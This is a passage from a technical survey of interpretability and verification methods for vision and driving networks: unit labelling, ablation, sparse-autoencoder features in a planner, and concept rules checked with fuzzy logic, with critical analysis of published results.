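Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, made an early attempt to attach a false-alarm rate to each label. They studied 64 units near the output of a scene classifier. Earlier work had labelled the units by comparing the objects in images that activated them with those in images that didn't. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and measured how often the unit fired on pictures found with its own label and on pictures without the concept. They repeated the second measurement at four thresholds, given here as a share of the unit's highest activation:

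| Label and units | Fires on its own concept (above 0) | On other images: above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation, unit 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper, unit 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper, units 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

At the lowest threshold, the unit for central reservations is active for nearly everything. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but must also miss some true cases. The table gives hit rates only for the lowest threshold. Requiring three skyscraper units to be active at once removes more than half of the false alarms and lowers recall by about three points. This real case resembles the earlier example, in which tyres, glass and low shapes together isolated cars.

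Dalal and colleagues then checked the margins on 1,050 images from ADE20K, the collection on which they had trained the network, and only some held. With the threshold at 40%, the false-alarm rate for "crosswalk" was 1.5% on Google's pictures but 9.8% on ADE20K. At each threshold, 13 to 23 of the 33 labels had a significantly lower rate on ADE20K. The final test of whether the margins carry over used only labels that had passed this check, so its positive result is weak evidence.

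They also misread the margin. The "buffet" unit fired on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong. But if one picture in 100 showed a buffet, at least 92% of the detections would be wrong. This is the same mistake as expecting the cyclist unit to be right 95% of the time.

False alarms are worth measuring because they can make a unit's label of little use. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, give the example of a "sky" unit that also fires for rivers and skyscrapers.

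*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applied the labelling method to another scene classifier, whose ten categories include highways and streets. A label was confirmed if its unit fired on at least 80% of the pictures found using that label, and 32 of 64 units passed. Unit 28, labelled "cars", passed by firing on 97.5% of car pictures, but it also fired on 72.8% of the other pictures, and its activations were not significantly stronger for cars. On a test set with equal numbers of both, only 57% of the pictures it fired on would show cars, compared with 50% for guessing.

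A second "cars" unit fired on 90.0% of car pictures and 45.5% of the others. The crosswalk unit was more selective, firing on 81.3% of crosswalk pictures and 23.4% of the others, but if crosswalks appeared in 5% of frames, only about 15% of its firings would be on frames with a crosswalk. Sen Sarma and colleagues report these false-alarm rates and test whether the difference in average activation is significant, which it is for 29 of the 32 units. But a unit can pass this test without being selective, and the rule for confirming a label doesn't take false alarms into account.

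### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

The methods above take for granted that each unit has a meaning worth naming. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, start by discarding units that probably don't. Their method works on the layer just before a classifier's output, in three stages:

1. *Select.* For each unit, divide the activation that only 1% of the images exceed by the median activation. A high ratio means that the unit responds much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one. The method keeps units with a ratio above 10 and takes the 20 images that activate each of them most.
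2. *Hypothesize.* Crop each image to the part that activates the unit most, and group similar crops. CLIP, the network that matches images with text, then picks the two best-fitting labels for each group from a fixed list.
3. *Verify.* Have an image generator draw pictures from each label, and measure the *activation rate*, the share of these pictures on which the unit fires. The threshold is the activation that the unit exceeded on only 1% of the original images.

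In ResNet-18, another general image classifier, unit 162 received the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both based on images that activated it strongly. The generated pictures of beards had an activation rate of 0.26 and those of curly coats 0.98, so the method rejects the first label and keeps the second. Rechecking the original images might not have settled this, since an animal with a curly coat may also have a beard.

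On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Ji and colleagues drop every label below the initial average and then average the rest. If four labels have rates of 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, dropping the two weakest raises the average from 60% to 85% without improving any label. Without the verification stage, their method scored 72.9%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare and is still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect.

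The activation rate helps to discard bad labels, but it measures only how often a unit fires for its concept. If unit 162 fired for every furry animal, the label "curly dense coat" could still score 0.98. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this weakness and find that tests on generated images generally favour labels that are too specific. For example, a unit for cars of all colours could pass as a "red car" unit.

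The strict threshold limits false firings, since the unit fires on only 1% of the original images. But if curly coats appeared in 0.1% of those images, at most a tenth of the firings could be correct. A complete test would also generate pictures of near misses, such as straight coats and woollen jumpers for this unit, or vans and empty roads for a car unit.

The generated pictures must also resemble what the network normally sees. For a network trained on satellite images, which differ greatly from the generator's pictures, the average activation rate fell to 75.5%. Ji and colleagues did not test on driving footage. A generator may produce a clean, centred car in good light, and a unit that fires for that car may still miss a partly hidden one in the rain.

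### Size, light and weather

A unit can do well on average and still fail for distant cars or at night. An invariance test checks for such failures by holding the concept fixed and varying one condition at a time.

Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, tested size invariance, motivated by pedestrian detection. She fitted concept vectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and in the object detector Mask R-CNN. The photographs came from COCO, which marks the joints of many of the people shown. She estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between joints, using standard body proportions, and used it to sort people into three categories: far, middle and close. Within each category, the tallest person in the image was at most about twice the height of the shortest.

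Schwalbe then compared vectors fitted to all sizes with vectors fitted to a single size. The all-size vectors did somewhat worse on some categories, but no worse than she expected given that errors on small objects lower IoU more. Single-size vectors sometimes did worse than all-size vectors even on the size they were fitted to. In the best layers, the single-size vectors pointed in similar directions to the all-size vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). She concludes that the networks represent body parts mostly independently of size.

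A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the vectors share a large component but also differ considerably. Those for distant people differed most, which fits with Mikriukov and colleagues' later finding that vectors for near and distant cars can form separate groups. The explanation based on IoU is plausible, but a real weakness in detecting distant people is also possible. Comparing the share of people found at each size would help to distinguish the two.

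Schwalbe tested weighted sums of many units, so her result doesn't show that any single unit is invariant. A single unit doesn't have to be invariant if one unit in a group covers near cars and another covers distant ones. In that case, the engineer should test the group as a whole.

Her experiments don't cover lighting or weather. Lighting could be a problem, since when Plebe and Da Lio compared one scene in four lights, the car entries in their first network changed with the light while the cars stayed nearly the same. A fuller test would use many places, each recorded in sun, at dusk, at night and in rain, with the same threshold throughout. Simulated recordings or edited images make it easier to keep the traffic identical, though a unit may respond to traces of the rendering or editing.

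As with the groups of road scenes, the results need to be reported separately for each condition. If a car unit has a recall of 92% by day and 60% at night, and nine tenths of the test frames come from daytime, its overall recall is 89%, which obscures the fact that the unit misses four in ten cars at night.

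## Checking that the network uses the units

A car unit can respond to every car and to nothing else without affecting the network's output. To test whether the network uses it, an engineer can change the unit and measure how the output changes, though this can miss a real effect if other units do the same job. An engineer can also change the image, for example by painting out a car, and measure how the units respond. This doesn't test whether a unit affects the output, but it gives cleaner evidence of what the unit responds to than a collection of photographs does, because ideally only one thing differs between the two images.

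### How a backup unit hides an ablation

A group of units is *necessary* for an output if the network can't produce the output without them. It is *sufficient* if the network produces the output when those units alone signal the concept. In the example below, units A and B each have an activation of 1 when there is a car ahead, and the network brakes if their sum exceeds 0.5.

| Scene | Change | Unit A | Unit B | Sum | Brakes |
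|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Car ahead | A set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Car ahead | B set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Car ahead | both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Empty road | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Empty road | A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Either unit alone is enough to make the network brake, but it does not brake if both are removed. An engineer who removed the units one at a time would therefore see no change in braking and might conclude that the network uses neither. Recording the sum as well as the decision would reveal the dependence, because removing one unit lowers the sum from 2 to 1.

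Even the sum can fail to reveal it if unit A suppresses unit B from an earlier layer. Say B's activation is 1 minus A's when there is a car ahead. B normally stays at 0 but rises to 1 when the engineer removes A, so the sum is 1 either way. B would also fail every selectivity test, because it never responds to cars while A is working.

Testing units in pairs would catch both cases, but a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs. Researchers therefore usually rank the units first and remove groups from the top of the list.

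### The debate over single-unit ablation

If selective units did most of the work, removing them should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They scored each unit's selectivity for the classes that the network outputs:

```
selectivity = (highest class average − average of the other classes)
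              / (highest class average + average of the other classes)
```

A unit with an average activation of 3 for cars and 1 for the other classes has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. For handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of only 0.095. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

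Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy can miss large losses in single categories. When they removed one unit selective for beds from a classifier with 365 scene categories, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity was a good guide to the largest loss its removal caused in any one category, though still a poor guide to the overall loss.

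They found even clearer effects when they removed groups of units. Removing the five units that mattered most to a category lowered accuracy on that category by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar difference between targeted and random removal in an audio model. Engineers should therefore report the effects of ablating a driving network's units separately for each kind of scene, as with selectivity.

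Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't settle whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place. It only tests a finished network that learned to work with the unit in place. They instead added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity:

```
loss = classification error − α × average selectivity
```

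With a negative α, training makes the units less selective. In one classifier, this reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, selectivity fell almost to zero and accuracy dropped by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The most selective combinations of units also became less selective, which suggests that training had not merely moved the selectivity from single units to combinations.

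These results are good evidence that a classifier can do well without units that each favour one class. They are weaker evidence about concepts, which can span several classes. A unit that responded equally to the four vehicle classes in CIFAR-10 and to none of the six animal classes would be a perfect vehicle unit, but its class selectivity would be only 0.5. Penalising class selectivity also produces a different network, so it doesn't show whether an existing network relies on its selective units.

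Later findings are more mixed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when researchers removed several units at a time, as expected if backup units had hidden part of the effect. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units matter for learning in the first passes through the training data. It also cites a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, which found that more selectivity protected networks against deliberately manipulated images, while less selectivity protected them against natural disturbances.

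The newest result again suggests that the units that respond to a concept may not be the ones the network uses. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a network that redraws hidden parts of radar images. They ran it on the same scenes with and without speckle, a grainy noise typical of radar, then copied the clean activations of chosen units into the noisy run. Copying the 36 units that responded selectively to speckle made the redrawn scene slightly worse, while copying 64 other units recovered 44.1% of the accuracy lost to speckle. When the 36 selective units were kept at their noisy values, 96.5% of such a gain remained.

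Singh and Krishna also copied the 64 activations from a different scene, scaling the changes to the same size. This made the result worse, so the benefit came from information about the right scene, not the size of the change. The experiment shows that a unit's strong response can be a poor guide to whether the network uses it. However, the speckle units tracked noise, which the network had no reason to redraw. A driving network has more reason to use a car unit, because cars are part of the scene.

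### Shifting the entries behind a steering command

An early tool for driving networks changed hidden entries and watched both a picture and the steering. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, trained a variational autoencoder with 32 latent entries together with a steering network of just 19 neurons. Unlike Plebe and Da Lio, they reserved no entries for particular concepts. Their automatic latent perturbation tool looks for each entry's meaning afterwards:

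1. Encode an image, then shift one entry up by two standard deviations and, separately, down by two.
2. Decode both versions and subtract one picture from the other.
3. Keep the tenth of the pixels with the highest values in this difference, and use a segmentation network to find which classes, such as road or car, cover most of the marked regions.
4. Feed both shifted vectors to the steering network and calculate an *impact score*.

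The impact score is the average difference between each pair of three steering commands: the original, the one after the upward shift and the one after the downward shift. If these are 1.0, 1.6 and 0.7, the differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, and the impact score is 0.6.

The tool's examples include entries that affected road edges and vehicle outlines. Impact scores ranged from about 0.1 to 2.5 in the 10% of images with the worst steering predictions, and from 0 to 0.5 in the 10% with the best. One entry varied especially widely in the worst 10%. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that it may reflect unexpected conditions or moving obstacles, but they don't test this.

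Using the same change to test both the picture and the steering was a useful idea, but the labels are weak. The tool always marks a tenth of the pixels, so an entry that barely affects the picture still gets a label. The size of the shift is also a problem because it depends on the standard deviation, which is the encoder's uncertainty about that entry in that image and is small when the entry carries precise information. With a variance of 0.01, the entry moves by only 0.2, even if it varies by several units between images. The test then covers a small part of the entry's normal range and may underestimate its influence.

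The autoencoder also made the steering less accurate. The test error was 4.67 with the autoencoder and 3.22 with a conventional convolutional front end and the same kind of steering network, though errors varied widely between test segments.

### A planner with one camera

Gagvani and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on an end-to-end driving model. They trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's recordings of difficult driving situations. The model takes the front camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route command (straight, left or right).

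The past motion and route command set the starting values of a hidden vector with 384 entries. Four processing blocks then add information from the image. The model uses the final vector to generate 50 paths for the next five seconds, predicts how far each would be from the human driver's path, and chooses the one with the smallest predicted distance. On average, its chosen path was 1.40 metres from the driver's, slightly closer than those of three comparable models.

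The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final vector. Its dictionary has 384 features, and at most 24 are active at once. Each feature describes a plan in progress, not just an image, as in the dictionary that Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS.

### Four clusters and an input the model already had

To see whether the features form groups, Gagvani and colleagues kept the 258 that were active in 0.5% to 50% of scenes. They linked pairs that tended to be active in the same scenes, with a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. A second clustering method gave 94.3% of the features the same label, so the grouping doesn't depend much on the chosen threshold.

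One cluster was most active in left turns, one in right turns and two in straight driving. The two straight clusters differed mainly in speed. When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes overall (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right).

The model receives the route command as an input, so the clusters show that it keeps this information, not that it recognises a turn in the image. The overall accuracy is also high partly because straight driving is so common. The three separate accuracies can average 98.3% only if between 78% and 89% of the scenes are straight, so always answering "straight" would be right 78% to 89% of the time. Speed is also an input, through the past motion.

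### How much of the variation comes from the image

A more informative test separated the inputs. Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route commands and two invented histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
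| Route command | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Command and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and command in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and motion in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

A share "in combination" means that the effect of one input depends on another. For instance, a feature might respond to a red left-turn arrow only when the route goes left. Combinations that involve the image account for 18.5% of the variation, which brings the image's total share to about a third. The other two thirds come from the command and motion, without the image.

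That rules out features that merely copy the command and speed, though the exact shares depend on the test. It gave turns twice as much weight as straight driving, while most real driving is straight. It also paired images with commands that may not have suited them, such as "left" on a road with no left turn. The image's share includes everything that differs between two photographs, such as traffic lights and the colour of the sky.

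### Turning a green light red

Gagvani and colleagues isolated the effect of single objects by editing images while keeping the past motion and route command the same. An object detector listed the objects in each scene, a vision-language model proposed at most one suitable edit from a fixed list, and an image editor carried it out. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

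The planner processed both versions of each image, and the researchers recorded how much each feature changed. In one pair, turning the light red caused large changes in a few features, and the planner chose a full stop instead of driving on. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the chosen path. Because only the image changed, the command and past motion can't explain these differences.

The editor sometimes changed more than intended. In one failed example, it added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted parked cars. Another edit put a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path, so the car had no reason to brake. A third added a clear stop sign, but the plan barely changed.

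An engineer could check whether features respond to traces of the editing by using the image editor to change something irrelevant to driving, such as the colour of a shop sign. Features that react to a red traffic light should change much less under that edit. Gagvani and colleagues don't report such a control.

### Raising one feature at a time

The second experiment was *steering*, in which the researchers raised a feature by hand and let the rest of the model produce new paths:

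```
new activation = old activation + α × scale
```

The scale is usually the standard deviation of the feature's activations in the scenes where it is active, and α is set to 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. If a feature has an activation of 0.5 and a scale of 0.2, the strongest setting, α = 2, raises the activation to 0.9. The researchers tested each feature in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, and measured changes in braking, sideways movement, curvature and other properties of the plan.

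Some features had consistent effects. For example, raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. This feature belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, so someone who named it after its cluster would not have predicted this effect. It may respond to reasons to slow down that arise at high speed.

### Do the two experiments agree?

Editing a scene to turn a light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian gives the planner a reason to brake. If the planner brakes because a feature rises after the edit, raising that feature by hand should also increase braking. Raising a feature that falls after the edit should reduce braking. Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to each edit and compared each feature's change after the edit with the change in braking when they raised it by hand.

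The sign of a feature's response to the edit matched the sign of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between the size of the response and the effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive but moderate, though "weak" would be more accurate, especially since they had already selected the most responsive features. An engineer who picked a feature because it responds to red lights would have little idea how raising its activation would affect braking.

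The planner may still use the features. An edit changes many features together, while steering raises only one, so the others may compensate for the steering or account for most of the edit's effect. The researchers also steered each feature in the scenes where it was most active, which did not necessarily contain traffic lights. They only raised features, so interpreting the result for a feature that falls at a red light requires assuming that raising and lowering it have opposite effects.

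They also tested whether ordinary driving scenes predict the effects of steering. For 270 features, they correlated the feature's activation with each property of the plan in unedited scenes, then compared this with the effect of raising it:

| Property of the plan | Signs that match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement | 59.7% | 0.686 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Difference between the two best scores | 58.1% | 0.233 |
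| Spread of the 50 paths | 61.5% | 0.231 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 |

Sideways movement looks fairly predictable, with a correlation of 0.686, but a few features with strong effects probably account for much of that, since the rank correlation is only 0.349. For curvature, the prediction was wrong more often than right. Gagvani and colleagues attribute this to numerical sensitivity, which is plausible because the curvature formula divides each change of direction by the distance travelled, which is tiny when the car is nearly stationary.

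### Using the features to choose better paths

The planner often generates a better path than the one it picks. Its choice ranked on average 16.7th out of 50 by distance from the human driver's path. Gagvani and colleagues therefore trained an *adapter*, a small network that corrects the score of each path and leaves the paths themselves unchanged. It receives the path, its original score and information about the scene. They compared three sources for that information:

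| Information about the scene | Average rank of the chosen path | Reduction in path error |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 16.7 | – |
| Original hidden vector | 16.2 | 2.74% |
| New encoder, trained with the adapter | 16.1 | 2.86% |
| Sparse features | 15.6 | 3.44% |

The sparse features reduced the error most, but the original vector gave 80% of that improvement. With an average error of 1.40 metres, the reductions are about 4.8 and 3.8 centimetres, so the features themselves contributed about one centimetre. The researchers report only one result per adapter, so it is unclear how much of that centimetre would remain after retraining.

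The features may well make the information easier to learn from. But the adapter is a new network trained to read them, so its success doesn't show that the original planner uses them. The steering experiment is more relevant to that question.

All these tests were *open-loop*, meaning that the model planned a path from a recording and its plan had no effect on what happened next. In real driving, braking a little late changes the car's speed and the next image, which then change the next plan. A feature with a small effect on one plan could therefore have a large effect over ten seconds, or the planner could correct for it. The tests also cover only one model with a single camera.

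### Activations the network never produces

Steering can also produce feature values that never occur in normal driving, and often will when it adds two standard deviations in the scenes where the feature is already highest. The network's response to such values may reveal little about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that an intervention can produce an unnatural combination of activations even when each value is normal on its own. Suppose the natural activations of two units all lie within a circle of radius 1, and one image gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Taking the first value from the first image and the second value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. In a driving network, one unit might track how large the car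 ahead appears and another how low it sits in the picture. Both activations rise as the car gets closer, so setting only one to zero creates a combination that no real car would produce.

In language models, Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Some departures are harmless because later layers don't respond to them, but others can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. For example, a feature might never exceed 4 in real driving, while a later unit that triggers braking responds only when the feature exceeds 5. Raising the feature to 6 would then make the car brake. An engineer who expected a "red light" feature to cause braking would take this as confirmation, even though the pathway plays no part in normal driving.

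Removing a unit can also create unusual activations, and the best replacement value depends on the unit. When Morcos and colleagues removed units from a CIFAR-10 classifier, setting them to zero did less damage than setting them to their average. This makes sense for units with a ReLU, which are often at zero. For example, a unit that is 0 in nine images out of ten and 10 in the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes. For a unit that is rarely near zero, the average may be safer. Motzkus and Bernhard used only zero when they removed three features from GTRS, so part of the effect could come from unusual activations.

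Edited image pairs offer more realistic values. If turning a light red makes the planner stop, an engineer can run the red version but replace the features that changed with their values from the green version. If the planner now drives on, those features are necessary for the stop. Copying their red values into the green version tests whether they are sufficient. Copying the whole group at once reduces the risk that a backup feature hides the effect, and it preserves combinations of values that normally occur together. Singh and Krishna's controls, which copy the same number of random features and copy values from a different scene, would also fit here.

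Some combinations can still be unnatural, because the copied features may not fit the unchanged ones. The engineer can measure how far the altered vector lies from those that real images produce, and give less weight to the result when the distance is large. Grant and colleagues also propose a training penalty for methods that learn which directions to swap. In a test on a language model, the penalty kept the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less effective.

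## Concept rules and safety arguments

An engineer can compare the readout for one concept with the rest of the network's output. If the readout detects a head at some spot in the image and the network detects no person there, one of the two is probably wrong. A *concept rule* expresses such a relation in a form that a computer can check on every image.

### From a readout to a rule

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, wrote rules for two trained object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, without changing either network. Their main rule is that a body part belongs to a person. Checking it at a pixel requires two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how strongly the pixel looks like an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle, and is computed with concept vectors fitted to the detector's hidden layers.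 The second is for "person", and each pixel inside one of the detector's boxes gets that box's confidence score.

Ordinary logic needs a yes or no for each number, so it ignores how confident the network was. *Fuzzy logic* works with the numbers themselves. In its Łukasiewicz version, the rule "if head, then person" has this truth value:

```
truth = min(1, 1 − head + person)
```

With values of 0.9 for head and 0.6 for person, the truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7. The alarm value is 1 minus the truth value, here 0.3.

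| Head | Person | Truth value | Yes-or-no rule with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | holds |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | fails |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | holds |

Between the first two rows, the result of the yes-or-no rule flips, while the truth value falls only slightly. In the last row, the rule holds mainly because there is hardly any sign of a head.

One pitfall of fuzzy logic is that the Łukasiewicz "or" adds its inputs and caps the sum at 1, so five body-part readouts of 0.2 at one pixel would together count as certainty that a body part is there. Schwalbe and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies values, which gives 0.64 instead of 0.7 for the first row.

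### Results on everyday photographs

Schwalbe and colleagues fitted the body-part readouts on COCO's training photographs and tested the rule on separate COCO photographs, so the results don't come from road scenes. The readouts were rough, with IoU ranging from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes in Mask R-CNN, and from 0.14 for ankles to 0.34 for eyes in EfficientDet.

The aim was to find people whom the detector had missed. An image counted as faulty if pixels of missed people filled at least half of any window of 33 by 33 pixels. The monitor averaged the alarm values over windows of the same size and used the highest average. These are its F1 scores for picking out the faulty images:

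| Detector | Yes-or-no, cut-off 0.5 | Łukasiewicz, cut-off 0.5 | Yes-or-no, best cut-off | Łukasiewicz, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.146 | 0.282 | 0.455 | 0.462 |
| EfficientDet D1 | 0.421 | 0.557 | 0.749 | 0.752 |

Fuzzy logic helps considerably at the default cut-off but hardly at all at the best one. The best cut-offs were chosen using the test images, so the last two columns somewhat overstate performance.

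The scores are also less impressive when compared with raising an alarm on every image. Schwalbe and colleagues say that 27.7% of the images were faulty, but they don't name the detector. At that share, an alarm on every image would have an F1 of 0.43, only slightly below Mask R-CNN's 0.46. For EfficientDet, they highlight a setting with a recall of at least 98% and a precision of at least 60%. Their other figures imply that between 31% and 60% of EfficientDet's images were faulty, and near the upper end of that range an alarm on every image would do about as well.

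A stricter cut-off gives more convincing evidence. With it, the EfficientDet monitor reached at least 95% precision and at least 10% recall, so its alarms were nearly always correct, although it missed most faulty images.

The average truth value over all pixels was 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet. These averages are not very informative, because most pixels show no body part and so satisfy the rule automatically. In the worst-scoring images, Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around partly hidden people and seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets, while EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Engineers could add more pictures of these cases to the training data.

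A reverse rule, that every detected person should have a body part, is meant to catch false detections. Its best F1 was only 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet, partly because false detections were rare.

### Testing, searching and proving

If a rule holds on 3,000 independent test images, its failure rate on images of that kind is probably below 0.1%, because a rule that failed on one image in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of image the test left out, so a rule tested without fog may fail in fog.

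A search for failures starts from an image and changes it step by step in whatever direction lowers the rule's truth value. Finding one failure shows that the rule can fail. A search that finds none is harder to interpret, because a better search might have found one.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, such as all versions of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1%. One way to get a proof is to calculate the range of values each activation can take over that set. Suppose unit A stays between 1.0 and 1.4 and unit B between 0.2 and 0.5, and the detector reports a person if A + B exceeds 1. The sum is always at least 1.2, so the detector reports a person for every image in the set, and none can break the rule "if head, then person".

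With a larger change in brightness, A might range from 0.6 to 1.8 and B from 0.2 to 0.9. The lowest sum these ranges allow is 0.8, so the proof fails. But A and B may never reach their lowest values together, so it's possible that no image breaks the rule and the engineer needs tighter bounds to prove it. A successful proof about one photograph still doesn't apply to photographs of other pedestrians.

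### Searching for inputs that break a rule

An *adversarial attack* is a search for a small change to an image that makes a network's output wrong, for instance by causing it to miss a stop sign. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) proposed searching instead for changes that break concept rules, such as the rule that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign. To break this rule, a change must lower the stop-sign output while the readouts for "red" and "octagonal" stay high.

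They showed that every output that breaks this rule would also count as a success for an ordinary attack, but some successful ordinary attacks don't break the rule. The search therefore has fewer targets, which doesn't necessarily make one easier to find. They expected retraining on rule-breaking images to be especially efficient, but their short position paper included no experiments.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) reported the experiments in a longer paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*. They tested five image classifiers on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. To fit the readouts for signs, they generated 7,227 pictures that combined shapes, colours and symbols at random, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. A readout for "octagonal" therefore couldn't rely on the word "STOP", much as photographs of cars on grass help distinguish a unit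 that responds to cars from one that responds to tarmac.

They then retrained each classifier on equal numbers of original and altered images. In the most interesting test, they had first taught the classifiers a shortcut by pasting a small coloured rectangle into each traffic sign, with a different colour for each class. As a control, they also retrained on images altered to make the rules hold *more* firmly. The F1 scores on the original data were:

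| Classifier | Before retraining | After ordinary attacks | After rule-breaking images | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

Retraining largely removed the shortcut, but the control did almost as well as the rule-breaking images, so most of the gain must come from training on altered images in general. Dankworth and colleagues describe the rule-breaking images as significantly better than ordinary attacks for the larger models, but the difference is bigger than the typical variation between runs only for the vision transformer.

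Retraining on rule-breaking images also protected the classifiers against ordinary attacks, though often less well than training on those attacks did. For the vision transformer on normal traffic signs, the F1 score under attack rose from 0 to 0.69, compared with 0.87 after ordinary adversarial training.

The retraining could also ruin the readouts. In VGG-16, the F1 score of the readout for the stop symbol fell from 0.90 to 0.02, because the network changed while the readout's weights stayed fixed. Retraining on ordinary attacks damaged the readouts in the same way. Dankworth and colleagues report these figures only for transparency, since they don't affect the classification scores. But they matter a great deal for a safety argument, because a rule written with that readout is no longer about stop symbols.

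They also warn against judging a network by how often it satisfies its rules. If the octagon readout never responds, the rule about red octagons always holds, even in a network that has learned only the coloured rectangles. Engineers should therefore report both how often a rule's condition was met and how often the rule held.

### How far formal proof reaches

No one seems to have published a proof of a concept rule for a full-size road-scene detector. The 2022 work tested its rules on photographs, and the 2026 work searched for failures in classifiers of small images. The largest network for which such a proof is feasible is therefore unknown.

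Size is the main obstacle. If a ReLU unit's input can be either positive or negative within the stated set, an exact proof has to consider both cases. Twenty such units can produce about a million combinations, and a single convolutional layer with 64 units and 100-by-100 maps contains 640,000 ReLU values. Proof tools can rule out many combinations early or use approximate bounds like those for units A and B, but these bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

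To make the problem smaller, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, suggest pruning a network, splitting it at a layer whose concepts people can read, and checking the parts separately. A proof for the later part would start from a set of hidden activations instead of images, so engineers would still need to show that real images produce activations within that set. Dankworth and Schwalbe add that a linear readout has a flat boundary, which should make it easier to calculate which activations a layer can produce. They sketch this idea but don't test it.

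### A safety case for a perception network

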